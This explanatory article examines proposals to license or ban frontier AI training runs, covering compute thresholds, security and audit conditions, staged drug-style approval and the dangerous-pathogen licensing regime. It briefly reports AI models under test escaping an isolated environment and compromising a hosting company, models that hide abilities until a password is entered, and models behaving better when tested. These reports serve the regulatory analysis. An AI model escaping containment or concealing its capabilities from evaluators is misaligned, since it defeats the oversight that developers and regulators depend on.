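# Approval requirements and bans on risky AI training runs: conditions, enforcement and incentives

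## What it means to approve or ban a training run

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or develops an existing one further. The biggest runs use thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can afford them. Companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability are called frontier developers. An approval requirement would forbid these developers from starting a large run until a public authority consents. A ban would forbid certain runs regardless of what the company promises.

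Approval requirements and bans would both depart from most product law, under which a company sells first and pays for harm afterwards. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) traced support for licensing to a worry that some harms from advanced AI could be too severe to deal with only after they happen. Two US senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, had already proposed a framework that included licensing for advanced models.

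### How developers make a frontier model

A developer first buys a large cluster of AI chips or rents one from a cloud company. The law can apply at this stage, before any model exists. Smith gives the example of Microsoft and its partner OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres, and OpenAI could train only in a licensed one.

The next step is pre-training, the first large training stage. The model starts as a structure filled with random numbers and can do nothing. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the model's predictions as it works through an enormous body of text and other data. The finished numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A law could require approval before this stage or tests at intervals during it.

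In post-training, which follows, the developer trains the model further on narrower data, teaches it to use software tools, and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for success at tasks. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports that these later steps use far less computation than pre-training but can raise a model's capabilities considerably. A rule that covers only pre-training would therefore miss a good part of what makes a model powerful. A company can also skip pre-training by starting from an existing model.

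Next, the company's own staff use the model, to test it and to help with their work. The public may not know about the model yet, and a law about releases does not apply, but a law could cover internal use as well. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

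The last stage is release. Some companies keep the weights and give customers access to the model through a website or programming interface. Others publish the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, so anyone can download and alter them. An authority can demand changes to a model while only its developer holds the weights, but it has no practical way to recall the model once thousands of people have copied them.

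### Five legal instruments

The lightest requirement is notification. The developer must tell the authority about a training run but need not wait for an answer. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required notification for the largest models and computing clusters until President Trump revoked it.

A developer that needs approval for a training run must wait for permission before starting it. In Smith's sketch, OpenAI would apply for a development licence before training a frontier model, and later for a separate licence to deploy it. Whether any bill now in Congress would require approval before training is less clear than some headlines suggest. The bill usually cited is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with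 up to 20 years in prison* describes a permit system for advanced development, while *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, says federal approval would be required before deployment.

Under a release approval requirement, a developer may train a model without consent but needs approval to put it on the market. One example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Hawley and Blumenthal. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to comply with it before deploying a model, and would be fined $1 million a day if they deployed without doing so.

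A company licence covers a firm rather than any one model. In October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal published a framework for such a licence, modelled on bank charters. Congress would decide whether a firm valued at $1 billion or more may do business, smaller firms would apply to a new authority for a charter, and charters would come up for renewal every ten years. The framework is not yet a bill and does not define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

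Under an outright ban, developers cannot apply for approval. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, as summarized by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, would bar everyone from developing or deploying a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals would risk up to 20 years in prison, and companies would risk forced dissolution. The ban is hard to draft because it depends on what a finished system can do but must bind developers before they build it. The bill would also pause advanced development until a new federal department has safety rules in place. The pause would apply based on the amount of computation, which a developer can work out in advance.

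A power to halt a run, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, differs from all five because the run continues unless officials act, whereas a run that needs approval can't start until they do. A draft bill circulated by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would make stopping harder still, since the Commerce Department could block a model's release or use only by persuading a federal judge, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

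### The compute threshold

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. The threshold applies to the total number of operations used in training, not the number performed per second.

For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate the total with a short formula:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

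Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, in practice its weights. Tokens are the words or parts of words that the model processes in training. The six comes from the number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token, which is about two (one multiplication and one addition) while the model makes its prediction and about four more while the training procedure works backwards to find how to adjust the parameter.

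Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is four and a half times 10^25 and a little under half of 10^26. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives 10^25 as the starting threshold in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill, so the pause would cover this run. The testing programme in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not cover it, because that bill's threshold is 10^26. With the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 33 trillion training tokens to cross the higher threshold.

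Whether a developer crosses a threshold also depends on which computation the law counts. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the European Union's AI Act counts all the computation used to enhance a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. If the developer in the example uses another 6 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, its total rises to 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. This puts it over the higher threshold under the European method, but it stays under if only the final pre-training run counts. Under a third method, proposed in California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047, a covered model fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have legally counted as a new model.

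Lawmakers like to use training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training, an inspector can check it afterwards, and a compute threshold spares universities and small firms. But compute is a crude measure of danger that becomes less reliable as training methods improve, so a statute should not treat it as enough to determine risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends it only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

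### Three conditions an authority can attach

Permission rarely comes free of terms, and three sorts of term matter most for AI training.

A security condition requires the developer to protect weights, code and computers against theft and unauthorised use, or to contain the model itself. Protection is meant to stop a foreign state, a criminal group or a disloyal employee from stealing a dangerous model and using it without the developer's safeguards. Smith lists secure facilities and hardware, limits on who can access the model, programmes against insider threats, and hardware-level protection for the weights. Containment is meant to stop the model itself from reaching systems it has no permission to enter.

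A downstream-use condition makes a developer's permission depend on who uses its models and for what. It is meant to prevent misuse by customers, such as seeking help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. In Smith's version, the developer would have to monitor a deployed model's inputs and outputs, and report and deal with dangerous behaviour. This is the most awkward condition to attach to a training run, because the customers may not appear until months after the run has ended, and the developer is responsible for conduct it can only partly monitor.

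Auditor access gives an outside examiner the right to see models, records, staff and premises. This matters because a developer may misreport its own safety, dishonestly or by mistake, and an authority that relies on the company's paperwork would never find out. A discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June 2026 would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to company records, personnel and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Those auditors would check whether the company follows its own safety plan, but access alone does not show whether the plan is any good.

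### Why some want control before training

Requiring approval only at release may come too late. In Smith's example, a frontier model is trained on a computing cluster with serious security holes, and a rival country steals the weights before anyone applies to release the model. A release law also does not cover internal use. A company that never sells a model can still run it on its own computers, give it access to code and let it work on the next model.

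A model can also do damage without having any customers. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models being tested had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reinforcement learning can pose a similar risk, because models often act through software tools during this training.

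Smith notes that a law could take a middle course by requiring a licence only for deployment but refusing it to any developer that trained the model carelessly. This would give companies that intend to release a model a reason to train it carefully. It would do little about models that companies intend to keep for themselves, and it would not help recover stolen weights.

### Why others doubt that it can work

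One objection to approving or banning training runs is that danger is hard to judge before a model exists. More computation reduces a model's prediction errors fairly smoothly, but its practical abilities improve much less regularly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance rose well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring that hides steady progress. They may be right, but that does not help an official much, because for many dangerous tasks what matters is whether the model succeeds.

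Even a finished model is difficult to test. Smith wrote in January 2024 that the science of evaluation was in its infancy and that leading developers still found new capabilities after deployment. An official who must decide before training has only the planned amount of computation, a description of the data, and results from earlier models to judge by. Officials are therefore likely to refuse some harmless runs and approve some dangerous ones.

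Critics add that a permission requirement lets politics stop a technology. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation calling the Hawley–Blumenthal bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". His complaint has more force against refusing a training run because of a forecast, since the bill at least lets officials examine a real model. Smith, who favours licensing, concedes that excessive burdens could entrench a handful of powerful companies.

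The objection is strong against approvals that claim to certify a future model as safe, but weaker against approvals that set security conditions. An inspector can check locks, access lists and network connections before training starts, without predicting what the model will be able to do. Because abilities can jump unpredictably, the developer may not know in advance which run will produce a model worth stealing, which is a reason to require these protections early. Testing the model at intervals during training partly answers the objection to safety certification, but it replaces a single approval with a series of them.

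### The law at the start of December 2026

Neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have a general training approval requirement in force. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show certain models to the government before release. Under one clause, nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing models. The clause withholds a power from officials acting under the order but could not stop Congress from passing a licensing statute, although press accounts sometimes describe it as ruling licensing out.

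Congress has not passed any of the bills that would require approval for risky AI training runs or ban them. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author.

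European law is enforceable against AI developers, but it does not require them to get approval before training a model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some of them concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use, which are similar to the three conditions above.

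No general approval requirement for training runs exists to observe, so the evidence has to come from related rules and proposals. Bills and treaty drafts show what lawmakers would demand, and drug approval has inspired proposals for licensing in stages. The American rules on dangerous pathogens are a working example of a licence with security and inspection conditions. The 2026 export controls on Claude put a developer under something like an approval requirement without any licensing statute. Audit and disclosure laws, along with companies' own rules for stopping a run, indicate how much is achievable without official permission.

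## Staged licences modelled on drug approval

Drug regulators approve medicines in stages. A company needs permission to test a new medicine on people and again to sell it, and it pays for the experiments behind each request. Some researchers and campaigners want to license AI models in a similar way. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan by a Harvard undergraduate, draws mainly on aircraft certification and secondarily on drug approval. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a much shorter brief from the advocacy group ControlAI, proposes three separate licences.

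### How drug approval works

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines may go on sale. A company with a promising compound first studies doses and toxicity in the laboratory and in animals. It then sends the results to the FDA and asks for permission to begin human trials. The agency can take up to 30 days to review the request. Phase I trials test for basic toxicity in people who do not have the disease. Phase II and III trials, which can involve thousands of patients, test whether the drug is safe and effective in people who do.

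The company then submits its results in a new drug application, asking for permission to sell the drug. FDA experts take six to ten months to decide, and can inspect sites and question the data during that time. The trials before this review can last as long as a decade. After approval, the FDA can still order further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

Congress built this system slowly, and two of the main steps followed disasters. A 1906 law let officials act only against drugs already on sale. In 1937 an American firm sold a liquid medicine for throat infections after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required evidence of safety before sale. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, it also required evidence of effectiveness.

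### Why a veto gives companies a reason to test

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which the regulator both requires a company to run tests and uses the results to decide whether it may proceed. Either power would be weaker alone, because a company has little reason to look for problems if it doesn't need approval, and the regulator needs test results to base its decision on.

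The veto works because the regulator usually wants more certainty than the company does. Suppose a company would sell a product once it was 80% sure the product was safe, but the regulator insists on 95%. The company has to pay for experiments to close that gap, or it earns nothing from the product. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval comes from these experiments rather than from the official decision.

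A second incentive comes from a company's future products. Drug companies make more from new medicines than from old ones, partly because patents run out, so they will soon need FDA approval again. A company with a good reputation at the agency can expect better odds of approval and a shorter wait. Salvador expects AI developers to have the same incentive, because their models fall behind the frontier within about a year.

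Aircraft makers seek approval for new designs less often than drug companies do, and Salvador suggests this may explain why Boeing was willing to mislead the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) over the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a federal fraud charge. An AI developer could also be tempted to mislead its regulator if it believed its next model would be valuable enough to make future approvals unimportant.

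### From first consultation to release

Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy and follows one model through its approval process. This begins soon after the developer's previous release, while its engineers are still collecting ideas. The developer and the regulator informally discuss which design features and abilities the developer could later show to be safe. They sketch a timetable and can start working on ways to test anything unusual.

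This first step ends when the developer reports how much computation it plans to use. If the total for pre-training and fine-tuning is above 10^26 FLOP, the project needs certification. Most smaller projects leave the process here, but the regulator could keep one in if it falls just short of the threshold or relies on an untried design. No model was known to have exceeded the threshold when Salvador wrote.

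For a project that stays in the licensing process, the regulator appoints a board of independent experts and its own senior staff. The developer applies to this board for a training authorisation. In the application, the developer describes the model's structure, training data and intended use, gives the number of operations planned for each stage, including reinforcement learning, and names the data centres. The regulator certifies data centres according to how strong an attacker they could keep out, and a more capable model needs a more secure site.

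The most unusual part of the application is a forecast of how well the model will perform at each checkpoint, an intermediate version saved during training. The developer must give a margin of error and explain its reasoning. Before training starts, the developer must also have safety measures in place that are strong enough for abilities somewhat beyond the forecast. The board examines the forecast, inspects the security and can call in outside experts. Training may start only once the regulator authorises it.

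This partly answers the objection that nobody can judge a model before it exists, because the board only has to decide whether the forecast is reasonable and whether the protections match it. The developer also has a reason to forecast honestly, since a high estimate means paying for security it doesn't need and a low one risks having the run paused. But Salvador concedes that the forecasting methods may not detect abilities that emerge suddenly. In that case the regulator learns of the error only after the model has the ability, and whether the protections are sufficient depends on the safety margin.

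During training, the developer tests each checkpoint and reports the results. The regulator inspects the sites, confirms that the run matches the authorised scale and data, and compares the results with the forecast. If they fall outside the margin, the developer must revise its later predictions and may have to tighten security. The board can also stop the run. Salvador gives the example of a model that already matches the best existing systems a third of the way through training, when the developer expects it to improve a great deal more.

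During the same months, the regulator and the developer settle what the model must do to qualify for release. The regulator leads the writing of the requirements, and the developer leads the planning of experiments to meet them. Such requirements can be exact, as in aviation, where an aircraft's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. For a public chatbot, the regulator might set a maximum rate of harmful answers on a standard test for bias. It could also add special conditions for new features, as the FAA did 32 times for the Airbus A380. If a checkpoint suggested that the finished model would browse the internet unaided, the regulator could require the model to obey website files that list the pages automated visitors should not access.

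Doing this work during training saves time and lets the regulator use what it learns from the checkpoints. But the developer commits a hundred million dollars or more before it knows the full terms of release, a drawback that Salvador does not include among the challenges he grades. The developer may find that it can't meet the terms, or it may press the regulator to write terms that the half-finished model can meet. Published standard requirements would reduce both risks, and Salvador wants them, but they don't exist yet.

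After training, the developer carries out the planned experiments, using methods that try to draw out the model's worst behaviour. For requirements too abstract for a single test, the developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given activity is acceptably safe. The regulator gets full access to the model, including its weights. It repeats a sample of the experiments without telling the developer in advance which ones, and can add its own tests.

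If the board is not satisfied, it can ask for more evidence or reject the model in its current form. The developer can then retrain the model, which means repeating a large share of the tests, or propose a narrower use. Once the board is satisfied, the regulator issues a deployment card listing the permitted uses, and any other deployment is illegal. Use by the company's own staff also counts as deployment.

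The developer must keep testing the model after release and report harmful incidents. Regulators inspect the developer and can fine it, or suspend or revoke the certificate. The certificate needs no regular renewal.

### The problems Salvador concedes

Salvador grades twelve problems with his plan and calls five of them "deep", by which he means that approval regulation will not succeed without a lot more work on them.

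One is secret deployment. A company could finish a supervised run, copy the model and let its engineers use the copy before anyone has certified it. It could also show the regulator one model and release another. Researchers have built models that hide their full abilities until the user enters a password. Salvador's main defence against secret internal use is to protect and reward whistleblowers. He cites Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that lowered emissions during laboratory tests. In 2015 an employee defied supervisors' instructions and explained the devices to regulators.

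It is also hard to prove that an AI system is safe to release, because nobody knows how to write a complete list of requirements or has reliable tests for every item that might be on it. The FAA has thousands of detailed requirements for large aircraft, based on decades of flights and accidents, whereas an AI regulator would have to start with a few years of experience of a technology that keeps changing.

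The compute threshold also decays. According to research that Salvador cites, developers need half as much computation every eight months or so to reach the same performance, and chips deliver about twice as much computation per dollar every two years. A rough calculation shows the effect over four years:

Gain from better methods: 2^(48/8) = 2^6 = 64

Gain from cheaper chips: 2^(4/2) = 2^2 = 4

Fall in cost: 64 × 4 = 256

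A model that cost $150 million to train in 2024 would cost about $600,000 in 2028. Salvador quotes a forecast of $1 million for that year, which is close enough given how rough these trends are. The regulator has reason to lower a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because better methods let developers build dangerous models below it, but also reason to raise it, because cheaper chips let many more companies exceed it. Salvador suggests several thresholds with lighter duties at the lower ones, but he does not claim to have solved the problem.

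The fifth deep problem is delay. Salvador says no lead in frontier AI lasts more than a year, and he worries that slow approvals could make the United States lose its position. The median FDA review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, but even 11 months would be a very long wait for an AI developer. Salvador hopes to avoid such a wait by having the regulator work alongside the developer from the start. This would require a well-staffed regulator, and he leaves open whether the government could hire enough experts.

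He is more confident about catching secret training runs and calls that problem shallow. His confidence rested partly on Executive Order 14110, since revoked, which required companies to report large computing clusters. A very large data centre is still hard to hide, but a new regulator would need its own reporting rule before it could rely on catching secret runs.

### ControlAI's three licences

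ControlAI would require separate permission for each type of business, whereas Salvador would require it for each stage of a project. The brief proposes turning the government's AI Safety Institute, founded in 2023, into an independent agency under commissioners from both parties. Fees from the companies it regulates could fund the agency.

ControlAI's proposal would require a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of Salvador's threshold. The 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP run worked out earlier would need this licence but would not normally go through Salvador's process. The applicant would have to present detailed plans for reducing the risks of developing and deploying the model, including a way to shut it down. ControlAI does not describe checkpoints or say what evidence would be enough, so the agency would have to work out most of what Salvador tries to specify.

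The second licence covers computing power. Cloud companies and data centres would need it to operate above 10^17 FLOP per second, a limit on speed rather than total computation. They would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities, as banks do to prevent money laundering. The agency could then learn about a large run from the company renting out the chips, even if the developer did not report it.

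This second threshold is low. A data centre running at 10^17 FLOP per second would need 10^8 seconds, or more than three years, to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that speed, and at the $30,000 each that Salvador reports, they would cost around $3 million. The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 began at 10^20 FLOP per second, a thousand times higher. A low threshold makes it harder for a developer to split a run among many small suppliers, but the agency would have to license many businesses that could never train a frontier model on their own.

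The third licence applies to companies that build applications on a licensed model. Each would have to declare what the application is for and which sectors it will serve. For example, a firm that builds an assistant for hospital records would declare a medical purpose and still need whatever approval health regulators require. Approval would be automatic if the application closely resembled one the agency had already licensed and the model was no more capable. ControlAI also wants this licence to cover changes to approved models, especially those that make them more capable.

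This extends legal duties beyond the original developer to the company that builds the application, but the brief places no duty on the hospital clerk who uses the assistant. Any limit on the clerk would have to come from the application company, through contract terms or technical controls that keep the product to its declared purpose. ControlAI does not say who would be responsible if a customer got around those controls.

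A separate licence for applications is a more practical way to control use than a condition on the training run, because the company building the application knows its market. But many firms could build on one popular model, and the agency would have to issue so many licences that it would depend on automatic approval, which relies on what each firm says about its own product. The brief also does not make a developer's next training licence depend on how its existing customers behave. A developer could therefore keep its permission to train while others misused its last model, unless the agency chose to take that misuse into account.

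### Why a model is not like a medicine

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the drug-approval approach suits frontier AI, first because the product is hard to define. A medicine is a particular molecule, and every patient takes the same one that the company tested. Developers and their customers alter AI models all the time, by fine-tuning them or connecting them to new software, and either change can make a model more dangerous. If regulators treat every alteration as a new product, they will receive more applications than they can handle, but if they ignore alterations, their evidence will soon describe a model that nobody is using.

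Because AI models keep changing, it is also hard for regulators to learn from incidents. The FDA can combine reports from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug. Regulators may learn little about one version of a model from an incident with another version that had different training and tools. Salvador would have the developer notify the regulator of changes and repeat some tests. This should work while the developer controls the weights, but not for a model that anyone can download and alter.

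The next difficulty is uncertainty about harm. Drug regulators know that many medicines strain the liver, and they have established ways to measure the damage and estimate how often it will happen. The economist Frank Knight used the word "uncertainty" for cases where people can list the possible events but can't give them probabilities. With AI, people may not even be able to list all the possible harms. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI safety testing with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Testers tend to examine the dangers they have already imagined. An advanced model might also behave better during a test than in use.

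AI risks also spread in ways that the risks of an unapproved drug usually don't. Few people would want to steal a drug that failed its trials, but a thief who copies the weights of an unreleased model can run it anywhere. Developers can move to countries with weaker rules, and their models may cause harm beyond those countries. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should come before a large training run, or before a company operates a large data centre, but they do not settle the question.

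The comparison with drug approval is weakest when it is used to justify requiring permission before training. The FDA generally does not require chemists to apply before they make a new compound. A company first needs permission when it wants to test the compound on people. A training run is closer to making the compound than to testing it on people, so drug law offers little precedent for requiring permission that early. The case for a training licence has to rest on the danger of theft or escape rather than on the FDA's success.

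AI developers can also hide tests more easily than drug companies can. Drug trials need hospitals, outside scientists and human volunteers, and the company must register the drug with the FDA before the trials begin. An AI developer can run a test on its own computers, change the model and try again until it gets a good result. Salvador's plan to repeat a secret sample of the tests would catch invented results, but it would be less useful against a developer that had quietly tuned the model to the test.

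Carpenter and Ezell think the conditions for approval regulation of AI may not exist yet, though they don't rule it out. The drug system, they point out, took most of a century to develop. Lighter rules could help regulators learn what to measure. But Carpenter and Ezell admit that the worst AI accidents might leave no chance to learn from mistakes and improve the rules.

### Conditions that companies promise to meet later

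Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval programme has let companies sell drugs for serious illnesses before the evidence is complete, based on an early sign that the drug works, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must also run a confirmatory trial to show that patients actually benefit, but it already has permission to sell the drug by the time that trial is due.

In September 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals under the programme, and that companies had not yet completed the confirmatory trials for 104 of them. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial that had passed its original completion date, which is 13% of all the approvals. In four cases the delay was between five and almost twelve years.

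Carpenter and Ezell cite an earlier study of all kinds of follow-up commitments, not only those under accelerated approval. For drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments by 2013 and had submitted results for another 8. The remaining 51, or 60%, had no final result, though some may not have been due yet. A regulator can therefore wait years for evidence after a product goes on sale.

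Companies are not always to blame for the delay, because a patient who can already get a drug from a doctor has less reason to join a trial and risk receiving a placebo. But approval also weakens the company's incentive to finish the trial. The company can now sell the drug whether or not the trial is finished, so each month of delay no longer costs it a month of sales. The FDA's strongest response is to take away a medicine that patients are using.

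In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval. Companies can still sell the drug before the final evidence is in, but they must report on the trial's progress about every six months, and failing to pursue it with proper diligence is now a violation in itself. Congress also gave the FDA a quicker procedure for withdrawing approval.

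An authority that licenses AI training runs should require developers to meet every condition that can be met early, such as security and access for inspectors, before a run starts. If it accepts a promise to meet them later, it will have to enforce that promise by stopping an expensive run, and officials may hesitate to do that, just as drug regulators hesitate to withdraw a drug.

The authority cannot require test results before training starts, because there is no model to test yet. It can instead tie each test to something the developer still wants, such as permission to train past the next checkpoint or to release the model. If the developer plans to use the model only internally, the authority has to act during the run. It could also follow the 2022 reform and not let training start until outside testers are already at work.

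## Dangerous pathogens: a working licence with security and inspection conditions

American laboratories need federal permission to keep anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus and several dozen other dangerous organisms and poisons, officially called select agents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run the Federal Select Agent Program, which decides who may have them. The programme is a closer model for security conditions on a training run than drug regulation is, because it registers a workplace rather than approving a product.

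Congress first acted in 1996 because it worried about how easily people could obtain dangerous germs, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*. The first rule, according to *Pathogen Security*, covered only laboratories that shipped or received select agents, so a laboratory could keep an old collection without telling anyone. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to two senators and several news organisations, and five people died. Congress then extended the rules to every laboratory that possessed select agents and restricted who could handle them.

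### What a laboratory must do before it starts

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the conditions in its 2007 testimony *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*. A laboratory must name each agent it wants, the building where staff will use it, the purpose and methods of the work, and everyone who will have access. It also needs plans for safety, security and emergencies. In a fuller report in 2009, the GAO said inspectors visited each institution before it was registered and before each renewal, every three years.

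Registration covers only the work described in the application. Under federal regulations (eCFR), a laboratory must get an amendment approved before changing that work, and the regulator can require an inspection first. Some experiments, such as making a select agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it, need separate approval even in a registered laboratory. Salvador's plan for AI similarly combines certified data centres with separately authorised runs.

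The laboratory must base its security plan on an assessment of its site. The plan must protect the agents against theft, loss, release and unauthorised access, and cover computer systems, physical barriers and inventories.

The FBI checks each person who will have access, looking for criminal convictions and other legal bars. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) denied access to 18 people in 2024. But a background check may not identify a trusted employee who later becomes dangerous. In 2008 the FBI alleged that Bruce Ivins, an army microbiologist with 28 years' service, had sent the anthrax letters. He had analysed samples from the letters for the investigators. He died before any trial.

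Ivins had charge of a flask that originally held a litre of liquid, with 3 × 10^10 anthrax spores in each millilitre. Experts told GAO that normal counting errors could hide the loss of up to 5% of the material:

Spores in the full flask: 1,000 × 3 × 10^10 = 3 × 10^13

Loss that counting errors could hide: 5% of 3 × 10^13 = 1.5 × 10^12

A thief could also take a much smaller quantity and grow more. An inventory check can detect a missing vial, but it can't reliably detect a small amount taken from one.

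A laboratory may generally send a select agent only to another registered laboratory, and only after the regulator approves the transfer. This is the programme's nearest equivalent to a downstream-use condition, because the sender doesn't have to guess whether it can trust the recipient. In 2009 a Missouri company paid $110,000 to settle allegations that it had made three unauthorised transfers, according to *Select Agents and Toxins*, a list of settlements from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). The company had also allegedly filed papers indicating that two of the transfers had not happened yet, when it already had the agents.

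Federal inspectors can examine both the site and its records. They carried out 196 inspections in 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Their workload has sometimes grown much faster than their numbers. Between 2004 and 2008, the CDC's registered laboratories at the second-highest level of biological containment rose from 415 to 1,362, while its inspectors rose from 25 to 28:

2004: 415 / 25 ≈ 17 laboratories per inspector

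2008: 1,362 / 28 ≈ 49 laboratories per inspector

GAO found no evaluation of how this had affected the quality of oversight. Laboratories do much of the checking themselves. Federal rules, reprinted by the customs information site CustomsMobile, require them to inspect their rooms every year and to give staff the number of a government hotline for anonymous reports.

### Fines and suspensions

The regulator can respond to a violation in several ways. A laboratory with multiple or repeated faults normally has 30 days to correct them, or can follow a longer plan and report its progress, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*. In urgent cases, the regulator can suspend work on one agent, in one area or by one lead scientist.

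The Federal Select Agent Program can also suspend an institution's whole registration. Its letter *Suspension of Registration* (2021) ordered one institution to stop all work with select agents immediately and store them securely. The institution still had the agents, so the order depended on it to keep them locked away.

In 2009, GAO reported that the health department's inspector general could impose civil fines of up to $250,000 on a person and $500,000 on an institution for each violation. Anyone who lied on a registration form risked up to five years in prison.

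### The accidents at Texas A&M

Texas A&M University had registered to work with Brucella, bacteria that cause a long feverish illness in people and make livestock miscarry. On 9 February 2006, a researcher who normally worked on tuberculosis helped with an experiment that turned Brucella into an airborne mist. She was not authorised to work with Brucella or trained in its particular dangers, and the university had no approval for that kind of experiment. She caught the infection while cleaning the equipment. Investigators concluded that the bacteria had entered through her eyes because her protective glasses did not fit tightly.

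CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days later and recorded 47 faults, but none of the violations that were discovered later. They had no way of knowing about the infection, because the researcher didn't fall ill until more than six weeks after the accident. Her doctor first thought she had flu, and a state laboratory confirmed the real cause on 16 April. She told the university, which was legally required to notify the CDC immediately but did not do so for a year. The university also failed to report blood tests suggesting that three other workers had been exposed to Coxiella burnetii, the bacterium that causes Q fever.

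GAO investigators visited in November 2006 and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent. According to *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, all the key officials who knew about the incidents were at the meeting, but none disclosed them.

The Sunshine Project, a small non-profit that monitored biodefence research, exposed the cases while looking into laboratories competing to host a new federal facility. It obtained the university's documents under Texas's freedom-of-information law. The university reported the Brucella infection in April 2007, and on 20 April the CDC ordered it to stop working with Brucella. The group then published the Q fever cases. On 30 June the CDC suspended all the university's work with select agents, the broadest such order it had ever issued, according to *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) from CIDRAP, a news service at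 the University of Minnesota.

The CDC sent 18 investigators in July. They found that three vials were missing, that staff had done experiments without approval, and that unapproved people had access to select agents at least seven times (CIDRAP, *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab*, 2007). The suspension would continue until the university had dealt with every problem.

In September 2007 the university offered to pay a $10,000 fine. By February 2008 it had raised the offer to $1 million, which the inspector general accepted. Earlier fines had mostly been between $12,000 and $50,000, according to Katsnelson's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. The university formally denied liability, as parties to these settlements do, but its new president, Elsa Murano, answered "Essentially, yes" when a reporter asked whether it acknowledged the breaches.

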